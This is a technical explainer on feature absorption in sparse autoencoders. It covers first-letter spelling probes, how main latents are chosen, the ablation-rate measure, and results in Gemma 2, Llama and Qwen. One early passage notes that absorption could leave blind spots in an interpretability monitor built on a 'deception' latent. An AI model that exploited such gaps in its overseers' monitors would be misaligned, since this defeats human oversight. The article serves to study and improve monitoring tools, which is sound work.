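# Measuring feature absorption in sparse autoencoders with first-letter spelling and other known hierarchies

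## What feature absorption is and why measuring it needs a known hierarchy

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that researchers use to try to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. One unit of an SAE appears to detect a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", and fires on most words that start with S. It doesn't fire on a few of them because the unit for something more specific, such as the word "short", also represents the general concept there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

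The gaps matter when someone uses a unit as a detector. A person who monitors a model through its "deception" unit needs that unit to fire on all the deception the model represents, and absorption would leave gaps in cases that nobody has a reason to check. Such gaps are hard to find, so the main measures of absorption use the spelling of single words, where the right answers are beyond dispute.

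### Activations, latents and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation.

Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that when a token starts with S, the activation contains some amount of a "starts with S" vector. There appear to be more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one direction also picks up any overlapping concept present on the same input. Similarly, a single neuron can respond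 to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

An SAE tries to undo the overlap by exploiting the fact that only a few concepts apply to any one token. It takes an activation *a* and computes two things:

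f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and the corresponding unit fires when the activation points far enough along it. The function σ, typically a ReLU, sets negative values to zero, so most entries of *f* are zero on any token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction â, in proportion to how strongly the unit fires. The terms b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Training pushes â towards *a* while keeping *f* sparse, either by penalizing the size of its entries (an L1 penalty) or by limiting how many can be nonzero. This objective does not refer to human concepts, so their appearance in trained autoencoders is an empirical finding.

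An SAE's width is the number of units it has, which ranged from 512 to 131,072 in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues. Its L0 is the average number of units that fire on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Chanin and colleagues worked mostly with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. One of the SAEs they examined closely has 16,000 units and an L0 of 59.

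Earlier papers used "feature" for both the units of an SAE and the concepts in the model. This is awkward here because absorption is a mismatch between the two. Chanin and colleagues call the units "latents" and keep "feature" for a concept the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not track.

Two features form a hierarchy when the parent feature is present whenever the child feature is, though the parent can also occur without that child. The relation depends only on when the features are present, so "short" is a child of "starts with S" even though the word's meaning has nothing to do with the letter.

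### One latent instead of two

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short". Ideally, both would fire on the word "short", since both concepts apply, and the decoder would add their directions to reconstruct the activation.

The autoencoder can produce the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. If the "short" latent's decoder direction includes the "starts with S" direction as well as its own, the "starts with S" latent can stay off whenever the word is "short". Someone who inspects the "starts with S" latent will then see it fire on "snake" and "sun" but not on "short", for no apparent reason.

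To calculate the size of the saving, suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the child appears only when the parent does, and every feature has strength 1 when present.

| Input | Share of inputs | Latents firing, interpretable solution | Latents firing, absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child ("short") | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Parent only (other S words) | 20% | 1 | 1 |
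| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Full absorption cuts the mean number of firing latents by a sixth while reconstruction stays perfect. An objective that rewards only reconstruction and sparsity therefore scores absorption higher, though a person would prefer the solution without it. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that, for two features at right angles, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as the degree of absorption rises, provided the child ever occurs. The L1 penalty falls less if training holds every decoder direction to unit length, as it does for many SAEs. The combined latent must then fire at about 1.41 instead of 1, so the penalty falls from 0.30 to roughly 0.27.

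The rates in the table come from an experiment that Chanin and colleagues ran on artificial data. They built activations from four features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one in its own latent. They then made the second feature (the child) occur only alongside the first (the parent), while keeping the child's overall frequency the same. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, but the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. Because the child's frequency hadn't changed, we can attribute the change to the dependence between the features rather than to the child's rarity. When feature strengths varied slightly, absorption was sometimes partial, with the parent's latent still firing weakly when the child was present.

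Recent theory suggests that absorption extends beyond this example. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best possible sparse decomposition must satisfy. One is that no latent turns on only while another is active. The interpretable solution breaks this condition, because the "short" latent would turn on only while "starts with S" was already on. The analysis covers an idealised problem without the limits of a real encoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a different explanation, illustrated with "dog" and four breeds, in which training can settle into absorption whenever concepts form a hierarchy. If these accounts are right, a gap in where a latent fires is poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept, because the gap may come entirely from the sparse autoencoder.

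### Splitting, misses and a second meaning of the word

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, a seemingly harmless effect that Bricken and colleagues described first. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a scheme that writes binary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover what the single latent had covered. Chanin and colleagues found a spelling example in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent fires on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". Used together, these two latents can detect the letter with little loss.

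In absorption, the general latent comes to mean "starts with S, apart from certain words", and latents that seem to concern something else detect the exceptions. Someone who sees a latent labelled "short" has no reason to count it as part of a spelling detector. Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a problematic form of splitting. In practice, it differs from other splitting because some of the latents that share the feature are not recognisable as detectors of it.

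Absorption can be hard to tell from splitting. In the 4,096-latent SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the". A different latent fired on those examples. Because this second latent was also specific to Arabic script, the case looks more like splitting than absorption. But the first latent would have had the same gap if a latent for a particular Arabic word had absorbed the Arabic-script direction.

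Gaps can also occur without another latent taking over. The latent's firing threshold may be too high for a weak instance of the feature, the SAE may omit the feature from its reconstruction on that token, or the model may not represent the feature there. In absorption, by contrast, the feature is present in the activation and the reconstruction still contains it through another latent. A count of missed detections does not distinguish these cases.

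Papers have begun to use "feature absorption" in different senses, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it for a parent feature (fruit) and its children (apple, banana, pear) collapsing into one shared direction, so that the distinctions between the children are lost. In the sense used by Chanin and colleagues, the child's latent survives and the parent's latent stops firing. A high score under one definition therefore doesn't imply a high or low score under the other.

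### What a measurement has to supply

Researchers usually work out what a latent does by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly. For the "starts with S" latent, this would produce a list of words beginning with S. "Short" would be missing, but so would thousands of other S words that didn't fit on the list, so its absence wouldn't reveal a problem. Activating examples help assess a latent's precision (how often the concept is present when the latent fires), but absorption is a failure of recall (how often the latent fires when the concept is present), for which they are almost useless.

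One response is to generate new test cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the latent. They did this for 2,061 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Of the 1,347 that scored as highly interpretable on an automated test, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. These latents seem to have missed texts they should have activated on. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its true examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

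A latent can look clean and still have poor recall, and finding this out required no labels. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, one with a clear cause. Their score does not identify that cause because it does not show whether another latent took over. Ten texts modelled on a latent's best examples could also easily miss its failure to fire on a handful of particular words.

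Measuring absorption itself requires labels from outside the SAE that show where a latent should have fired. Bricken and colleagues had such labels for Arabic, because the script occupies its own blocks of character codes, and they reported a correlation of 0.74 between their latent and the script over 40 million tokens. They acknowledged choosing features for which such a test was easy to write. A latent for text about fantasy games would have been much harder to check.

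Labels show only where the latent misses the feature. Researchers also need a reference direction for the feature, which they get by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the model's activations. If the probe recognises "short" as an S word, the activation contains that information and the SAE's latent has missed it. Researchers can also use the probe's direction to check whether other latents contain part of the feature, even latents whose descriptions have nothing to do with spelling.

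Finally, the measure has to identify the latent that absorbed the feature. Dozens of latents may fire on a single token, and several may align slightly with the probe by chance. One method is to switch latents off and check whether the model's answer gets worse, which is how Chanin and colleagues traced the missing S of "short" to a latent for that word. Another is to calculate how much of the reference direction each latent contributes. The two methods rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same SAE.

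First letters are an unusually good hierarchy for measuring absorption. A few lines of code can label every alphabetic token in a model's vocabulary without human judgement. Each token is by definition a child of its first letter, which gives 26 parents to test. To name a token's first letter, the model must have learned it, because it receives "short" as a single token and not as five letters. Gemma 2 2B, the model Chanin and colleagues used most, names first letters with high accuracy when prompted with a few examples.

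Spelling is still not typical of what people want SAEs for. The follow-up post *toy models of feature absorption in saes* points out that hierarchies exist almost anywhere one can say "X is Y", such as "dogs are animals" or "3 is a number". Absorption could be at least as common in these hierarchies. But to measure it, somebody would first have to decide which words count as animals. For a feature like deception, people might not agree on the labels, and even if they did, they might not know whether the model's concept matches theirs.

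## Setting up the spelling task: tokens, probes and main latents

Chanin and colleagues developed a procedure for labelling the tokens, training a probe for each letter and deciding which latents count as the SAE's detectors for that letter. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight SAE evaluations, uses most of this procedure, so the two main measures of absorption share their early steps.

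### From a vocabulary to labelled activations

The task uses every token in the model's vocabulary that consists only of English letters, with or without a space in front. Tokenizers usually treat "dog" at the start of a text and " dog" in the middle of a sentence as different tokens. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 168,964 such tokens for Gemma 2 2B, with a median of 6,043 per letter. Capital and lower-case versions of a letter share a label. Many of the tokens are not English words. They include fragments such as "stal", names from program code such as "listBox", and Indonesian verbs.

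Researchers then put each token into a prompt for its first letter. The prompt opens with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should continue with " D". Researchers read the activation at the token " dog" rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation at " dog" can't depend on the words after it, and only the worked examples can indicate that spelling is about to matter. The number of examples varies between papers, from two in the prompt above to as many as ten in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

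Chanin and colleagues put 80% of the tokens in a training set and 20% in a test set, and evaluated both the probes and the SAEs only on the test set. Since "short", " short" and "SHORT" are three separate tokens, a random split can put variants of one word in both sets. Test accuracy may therefore overstate a probe's accuracy on words that do not appear in the training set in any form.

### One probe per letter

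For each letter, a logistic regression learns to tell tokens that start with it from all the others. Given an activation *a*, it estimates the probability that the token starts with the letter as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until tokens with the right first letter get high probabilities and the rest get low ones. The vector *w* has one entry for each dimension of the activation, so it is a direction in activation space. Zhang and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 0.958 for these probes on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

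Both measures count only the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Researchers usually compare latents with the probe's direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Choosing the main latents

The simplest way to find the SAE latent that detects a letter is to take the one whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Chanin and colleagues found that one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly for each letter. They also tried k-sparse probing with k = 1, which picks the single most useful latent for classifying the tokens. The results were nearly identical, so they used cosine similarity, which takes less compute, whenever they needed only one latent per letter.

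One latent isn't always enough, and deciding how many to include requires a score for how well a set of latents detects the letter. The usual choice is F1, which combines precision and recall:

precision = correct firings / all firings

recall = correct firings / all tokens that start with the letter

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 6,000 tokens start with S, and a latent fires on 4,000 tokens, 3,600 of which start with S. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.72. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a latent that fires on every token, or on only a few S tokens, scores poorly.

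To find further detectors, Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For each k from 1 to 15, they then trained an ordinary probe on only the k latents with the largest weights and recorded its F1. They added latents to the main set in order of weight, stopping when the next one raised F1 by less than 0.03.

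In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, the rule gives the letter L two main latents, one for lower-case l and one for capital L. Raising k from 1 to 2 increases F1 by about 0.08, and each later latent adds less than 0.01. For the letter N in the same SAE, no latent after the first raises F1 by as much as 0.01, so N has one main latent.

Chanin and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.03 after looking at examples like these. Genuine splits typically raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1 and other additions by less than 0.01, so they judged that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would work well.

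Some arithmetic suggests why the gap is so wide. A main latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.70 has an F1 of about 0.82. To raise that by 0.03, a second latent would have to catch another 4.4% of the letter's tokens, or about 270 tokens for a letter of median size. A latent for "short" catches only a few variants of one word, so it cannot join the main set. It has to stay outside that set to be detected, because the measures only cover absorbing latents outside it.

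Latents of intermediate breadth can be hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe one for the letter sequence "st" in an SAE with about 4,000 latents. It supplied the first letter on 306 test tokens where the main S latent did not fire, roughly a tenth of the S tokens in the test set. It also fired on tokens such as "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fired on started with S. Their version of the 0.03 rule excluded it from the main set and counted it as absorbing, though someone else might reasonably call it a split.

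Papers that reuse the task make this choice differently. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) assumes one latent per letter and reports the share of the probe projection that this latent leaves unexplained, so the harmless pair for L would worsen an SAE's score. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the 0.03 rule but accepts a latent as a first-letter detector only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* averages only over letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6. These conditions affect which letters are averaged, so two papers can both report "first-letter absorption" without measuring quite the same thing.

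Zhang and colleagues chose the main latents without a probe, ranking latents by their mean activation on a letter's tokens minus their mean activation on all other tokens. Across their Top-K SAEs (SAEs that let only the K strongest latents fire on each token), an absorption count based on this ranking correlated at 0.993 with one based on probes. The selection method seems to matter much less than the rule for how many latents to admit.

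An editing experiment suggests that the model uses the latents selected this way. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and the latent for a random other letter to its usual strength. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this substantially shifted the model's answer toward the new letter on average, but some tokens switched completely and others did not change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting the S latent to zero does nothing on a token where it was already zero, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

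### How well the latents detect letters

Chanin and colleagues compared the probe with Gemma Scope SAEs by mean F1 across letters, using the best-aligned latent for each letter. The probe scored higher than every SAE at every layer. Some gap is expected, because the probe was trained on labels and can use every dimension of the activation, whereas the latent is a single unit that wasn't trained to detect letters.

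The kind of error depended on sparsity. The letter latents were precise but missed many cases in SAEs with a low L0, while at a high L0 they caught most cases but also fired on many wrong tokens. Zhang and colleagues' later figures for Top-K SAEs from SAEBench show the same pattern. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for the latent best aligned with each letter's probe, in three SAEs with about 65,000 latents.

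| L0 | Precision | F1 | Number of letters for which the latent fires on at least half of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, the typical latent fires on fewer than half of the tokens that start with its letter. At 640, it fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters, so it is hardly a letter detector. F1 is highest between these values, but even there, more than half of the latent's firings are on tokens that don't start with its letter.

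In the Gemma Scope SAEs, mean F1 peaked at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading much into these peaks, because the best L0 differed by letter. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available, while others did best at around 30 to 50. An SAE chosen for its mean F1 could therefore be a poor choice for a particular letter, and presumably for other kinds of concept too.

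Recall drops at low L0, but this drop alone does not measure absorption. Showing that absorption rates also rise as L0 falls required the further steps of the ablation rate.

### Why spelling, and what it leaves out

Chanin and colleagues chose the spelling task because every token has a known label, so recall can be counted directly. For a concept like "sarcasm", a researcher would have to estimate recall from a sample, which would probably miss a gap that affects only a few words. Using single tokens also makes it clear which activation to read. A concept spread over a phrase could appear at any of several positions, so a latent that seemed inactive might have fired one token later.

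The spelling hierarchy has no exceptions, so every miss is unambiguous and absorption is probably stronger. In one experiment on artificial data, Chanin and colleagues let the child feature occur without its parent 5% of the time, and absorption became partial. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. Many hierarchies that people care about have such exceptions, so spelling may be close to a worst case for absorption.

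The spelling task uses isolated tokens, so it can reveal only latents that respond to words and parts of words. It can't show whether latents for more abstract concepts fail in the same way to activate on some of the cases they should cover.

Letters also have far more children than most parents do. With a median of about 6,000 tokens per letter and only 16,000 latents in total, an SAE can't give every word its own latent, so the letter latent still fires on many tokens. If a parent had only four children, four latents could cover all of its cases, and the parent's latent might disappear. Each of the four would cover a large share of those cases, so they would probably all count as main latents under the 0.03 rule, and the result would be classified as splitting. The threshold works well for letters partly because a single word makes up so little of a letter's cases.

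The task also depends on how well the model spells. Gemma 2 2B identifies first letters reliably, but when Chanin and colleagues had it spell whole tokens, it did worse on longer ones. The method would therefore be harder to extend to, say, the fifth letter of a word. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent spelling too weakly for the task to work as intended. They also point out that reliable labels exist for only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model, which limits any benchmark of this type.

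### Whether a probe direction is ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues treat the probes as "ground truths" for the feature directions in the model. A probe that classifies held-out tokens correctly shows that a linear classifier can read the letter from the activations, but it is less clear that the probe's weights point in the direction along which the model represents the letter.

Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates two groups of tokens, which can differ from the feature's direction when features overlap. Suppose a letter feature points along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature, whose strength varies widely from token to token, points along (0.6, 0.8). A good probe must not respond to the unrelated feature, so its direction will be near (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the unrelated feature. This probe can classify every token correctly, yet its cosine similarity with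 the letter feature is only 0.8.

Encoder directions and probes both serve to read out one feature despite interference from others, so it makes sense to compare them when choosing main latents. A decoder direction should instead match the feature as it appears in the activation. In the example, a latent that had learned the letter perfectly would have a decoder with a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to the probe.

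A probe's weights might also include a small component along the direction for an individual word, for example if "Short" and "SHORT" are both in the training set. The latent for "short" would then align slightly with the S probe even if the model had no general "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues have some evidence against this worry. The "short" latent in their main example had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, so the probe's direction made up about 1.4% of the latent's squared length. When they removed just that component, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer. This evidence comes from one token in one SAE, but the result would be surprising if the probe's direction had little to do with how the model spells.

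A harder problem is that the human label may not correspond to a single feature. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a language model's true features are unknown, and that "is letter L" might really be two features, "is capital L" and "is lower-case L". The L probe would then be a compromise between two directions, and an SAE with two latents for L would be correct.

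Zhang and colleagues found signs of a different mismatch, with SAEs learning roughly "the letter near the start" instead of "the first letter". For each letter in 36 SAEs, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Its precision, the share of the tokens it fired on that started with the letter, reached 70% in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". These latents fired on 25–90% of the tokens with the letter in second place, but on only 3–27% of those with the letter in neither of the first two places. If the model also represents "the letter near the start", some of the false positives that lower these latents' precision are errors in the label.

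The labels can also distort recall. Many of the tokens that the latents missed were not English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the model seemed to encode their first letter only weakly. In the most common type of case, the probe correctly classified a median of 97% of the letter's tokens that the latent detected, but only 36% of those that the latent missed. Counting only tokens that the probe classifies correctly removes many of these misses.

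No such filter corrects an error in the probe's direction. Such an error matters more when a measure adds up each latent's contribution along the probe, because every term depends on the direction. A measure based on switching latents off and observing the model's answer uses the direction only as a rough check on which latents are relevant.

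## The ablation rate: which latent causes the model's answer

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by switching off, or ablating, latents and checking whether the model still favoured the right letter. For each letter, they considered the tokens that the probe classified correctly. Their ablation rate is the share of these tokens on which the letter's main latents do not activate and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

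### Switching off a latent

The procedure follows one that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for tracing which latents produce a given behaviour. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so they write the activation as the reconstruction plus an error term ε:

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec + ε

Here fᵢ is how strongly latent *i* fires and dᵢ is its decoder direction. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on a small model, Pythia-70M, the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. With the error included, the sum equals the original activation, so the model behaves as it would without the SAE. Setting latent *i* to zero then removes only fᵢdᵢ from the activation, because the encoder doesn't run again and the other latents keep their values.

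Keeping the error term ε also helps to distinguish absorption from cases where the SAE leaves the first letter out of its reconstruction on some token. In those cases, the letter remains in ε, so the model can still answer, and switching off any single latent has little effect. The main latent has failed to fire on the token, but no other latent has absorbed the letter. However, ε may also contain part of a letter that the SAE mostly reconstructed, which would make the effect of switching off a latent look too small.

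To score the model's answer, Chanin and colleagues use its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. Their metric is the logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the 25 wrong ones:

m = g[y] − (1/25) Σ g[l], summed over all letters l other than y

where g[l] is the logit of the capital letter *l* and *y* is the correct letter. The ablation effect is the value of *m* after the latent is off minus its value before. A large negative effect means that the model was relying on the latent to name the letter. (The pseudocode in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its plots follow this convention.)

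An exact calculation takes one run of the model for each latent that fires, or about 59 runs per token in an SAE with an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues speed this up with integrated gradients, an approximation that covers all the latents at once. A gradient gives the rate at which *m* changes when fᵢ changes slightly. Multiplying it by −fᵢ predicts the effect of setting the latent to zero, provided the rate stays constant on the way down. It often doesn't, so integrated gradients averages the rate over several points between zero and the latent's actual value:

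effect of latent i ≈ −fᵢ × (average of ∂m/∂fᵢ along the way)

Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points. They found that a single gradient was accurate in most of the model but underestimated effects in the early layers of the residual stream, and that averaging helped considerably there. This matters here because Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from layer 3.

Gradients also seem to predict ablation effects better than probes do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared both kinds of prediction with the measured effects of ablation, and the gradients had a smaller average error. A probe can show that information is present in an activation, but the model may not use it, or may use it more on some tokens than on others.

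### The word "short"

The example that led to the measure comes from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 in this SAE looks like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. When Chanin and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing "snake", "soggy", "steam", "short", "soccer" and "sax", the latent fired on all of them except "short". The probe and the model both get the first letter of "short" right.

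Latent 1085, instead of latent 6510, fired on "short". It responds to variants of that word, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510.

A latent's contribution along the probe depends on how strongly it fires as well as on its direction. Latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words. If the two decoder directions are equally long and we set latent 6510's usual activation to 1, latent 1085 contributes 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 on "short", while latent 6510 contributes 1 × 0.52 = 0.52 on other S words. So the activation for "short" gets about as much of the S direction from latent 1085 as the activation for "snake" gets from latent 6510.

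Chanin and colleagues then ablated the latents that fired on "short", one at a time. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the metric by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. A drop of 6 logits cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400.

This result alone doesn't establish absorption. At layer 3, the model still has more than 20 layers left to work out the spelling from the word's identity. Switching off the "short" latent might remove that identity, so a later layer could no longer look up the first letter. The answer would then change just as much, even if the latent didn't contain the "starts with S" feature at all.

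A second experiment tested this possibility. Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder direction before ablating it:

d′ = d − (d · p) p

where *d* is the decoder direction and *p* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Ablation now took away everything the latent adds to the activation except its contribution along the probe. If the model had been relying on the word's identity, the answer should still have suffered. Instead, latent 1085 dropped out of the ten latents with the largest effects, so its small S component was responsible.

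### From one word to a rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues run a similar test for each letter of the alphabet:

1. Find the letter's main latents by k-sparse probing.
2. List the test tokens that start with the letter, that the probe classifies correctly, and on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, choose 200 at random.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent by integrated gradients.
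4. Find the latent with the most negative effect. Count the token as absorbed if this latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is larger than the next latent's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens starting with the letter that the probe classifies correctly. If step 2 took a sample, scale up the number of absorbed tokens first.

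Here is an example with invented numbers. The probe correctly classifies 2,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents are silent on 500 of them. A random sample of 200 misses contains 30 absorbed tokens, or 15%. Applying this share to all 500 misses gives an estimate of 75 absorbed tokens, and

ablation rate = 75 / 2,000 = 3.75%

Sampling adds some noise. With 30 cases out of 200, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2.8% to 4.7%. This matters little for an average over 26 letters and many SAEs, but small differences for one letter could be due to noise.

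In the example, the main latents miss a quarter of the tokens, and 15% of those misses are counted as absorption, which gives the rate of 3.75%. The remaining 85% of misses could have other causes, such as a firing threshold that is too high, or could be absorption that the rule in step 4 excludes, so the rate may understate absorption. The ablation rate cannot exceed the share of tokens that the main latents miss, so a detector with high recall will always have a low rate.

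The five steps don't include the second experiment on "short", so for most tokens that count as absorbed, nobody has checked that the effect disappears when the probe's direction is removed. The cosine threshold is meant to ensure that the latent is related to the letter, but it is a much weaker test.

### What the thresholds do

The measure has two thresholds besides the 0.03 rule for choosing main latents. Chanin and colleagues chose both by looking at individual cases, and describe each as roughly the midpoint of a range that would give similar results.

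| Threshold | Value | Range that should work similarly |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | above 0 and below 0.05 |
| Lead over the next latent's effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

The cosine threshold is mainly a low-compute filter that avoids running ablations on latents clearly unrelated to the letter. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected had cosine similarities of about 0.05 to 0.15, well above the threshold.

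However, a cosine of 0.025 is very weak evidence about what a latent represents. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between two random directions there has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Roughly one random direction in nine would pass the threshold, so if 59 latents with random directions fired on a token, about seven would pass. The "short" latent's cosine of 0.12 is almost six standard deviations from zero. Latents in a trained SAE don't point in random directions, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that identifying an absorbing latent depends almost entirely on the ablation effect.

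Requiring a lead of 1.0 restricts the count to tokens where one latent clearly dominates. It also ensures that the latent has a strong effect, because a latent can't lead by 1.0 unless its own effect is at least that large (or the next latent's effect goes in the other direction). On "short", the lead was more than 5, so any value in the suggested range would give the same result.

This threshold is in logits, whose scale varies between models. A lead of 1.0 is a larger difference in a model whose logits for the 26 letters are close together than in one whose logits are far apart. Chanin and colleagues tuned the value on the SAEs they inspected, so it is worth looking at some cases before reusing it on a new model.

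The metric itself involves another choice. Instead of the mean logit of the wrong letters, one could subtract the highest:

m_max = g[y] − max g[l], over all letters l other than y

The two versions differ when an ablation makes the model confident in one wrong letter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logits are 20 for S, 12 for T and 10 for each of the other 24 letters. Switching off a latent raises T to 22 and leaves the other logits unchanged, so the model now answers T. The max version falls from 8 to −2, while the mean version falls only from 9.92 to 9.52, which is too small a change to count.

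The choice seems to make little difference in practice. Chanin and colleagues expected that switching off an absorbing latent would mostly lower the correct letter's logit, which affects both versions equally. When they calculated absorption rates both ways for the Gemma Scope SAEs in layers 0 to 3, the curves had almost the same shape. They used the mean version, which gave slightly lower rates, everywhere else.

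### Rates in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Chanin and colleagues applied the measure to the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption rates rose as L0 fell and were higher in the wider SAEs. The highest plotted average was roughly a third of the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The rates showed no obvious pattern by layer.

Both trends fit the sparsity explanation. A lower L0 pushes the SAE to represent each token with fewer latents, and a greater width lets it devote more latents to single words, each of which could absorb a letter. The width result is more awkward for people who use SAEs, because a wider SAE is the natural thing to try when a narrow one seems to blur concepts together.

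Rates differ widely between letters, which the averages don't show. In the same set of SAEs, the plotted rates for M run up to about 0.8, while those for Z stay near or below 0.2. The letters with high rates also vary from one SAE to another.

In a later replication, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (kubadvorak) measured first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12. The rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The post does not specify whether these are ablation rates, but the ablation rates it reports elsewhere for spelling are similar.

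The ablation rate cannot exceed the share of missed tokens, and recall falls at low L0, so the trend might only reflect the number of misses. Zhang and colleagues used a criterion based on the probe instead of ablation, and also found that absorption increased with width and sparsity. But in their ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the tokens they missed. These SAEs had no real letter latent. Very low recall can therefore occur without absorption, and a measure that requires an absorbing latent can distinguish the two cases.

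To check that absorption isn't specific to Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE.

| Model | L0 of the L1 SAEs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 25 to 50 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 to 110 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

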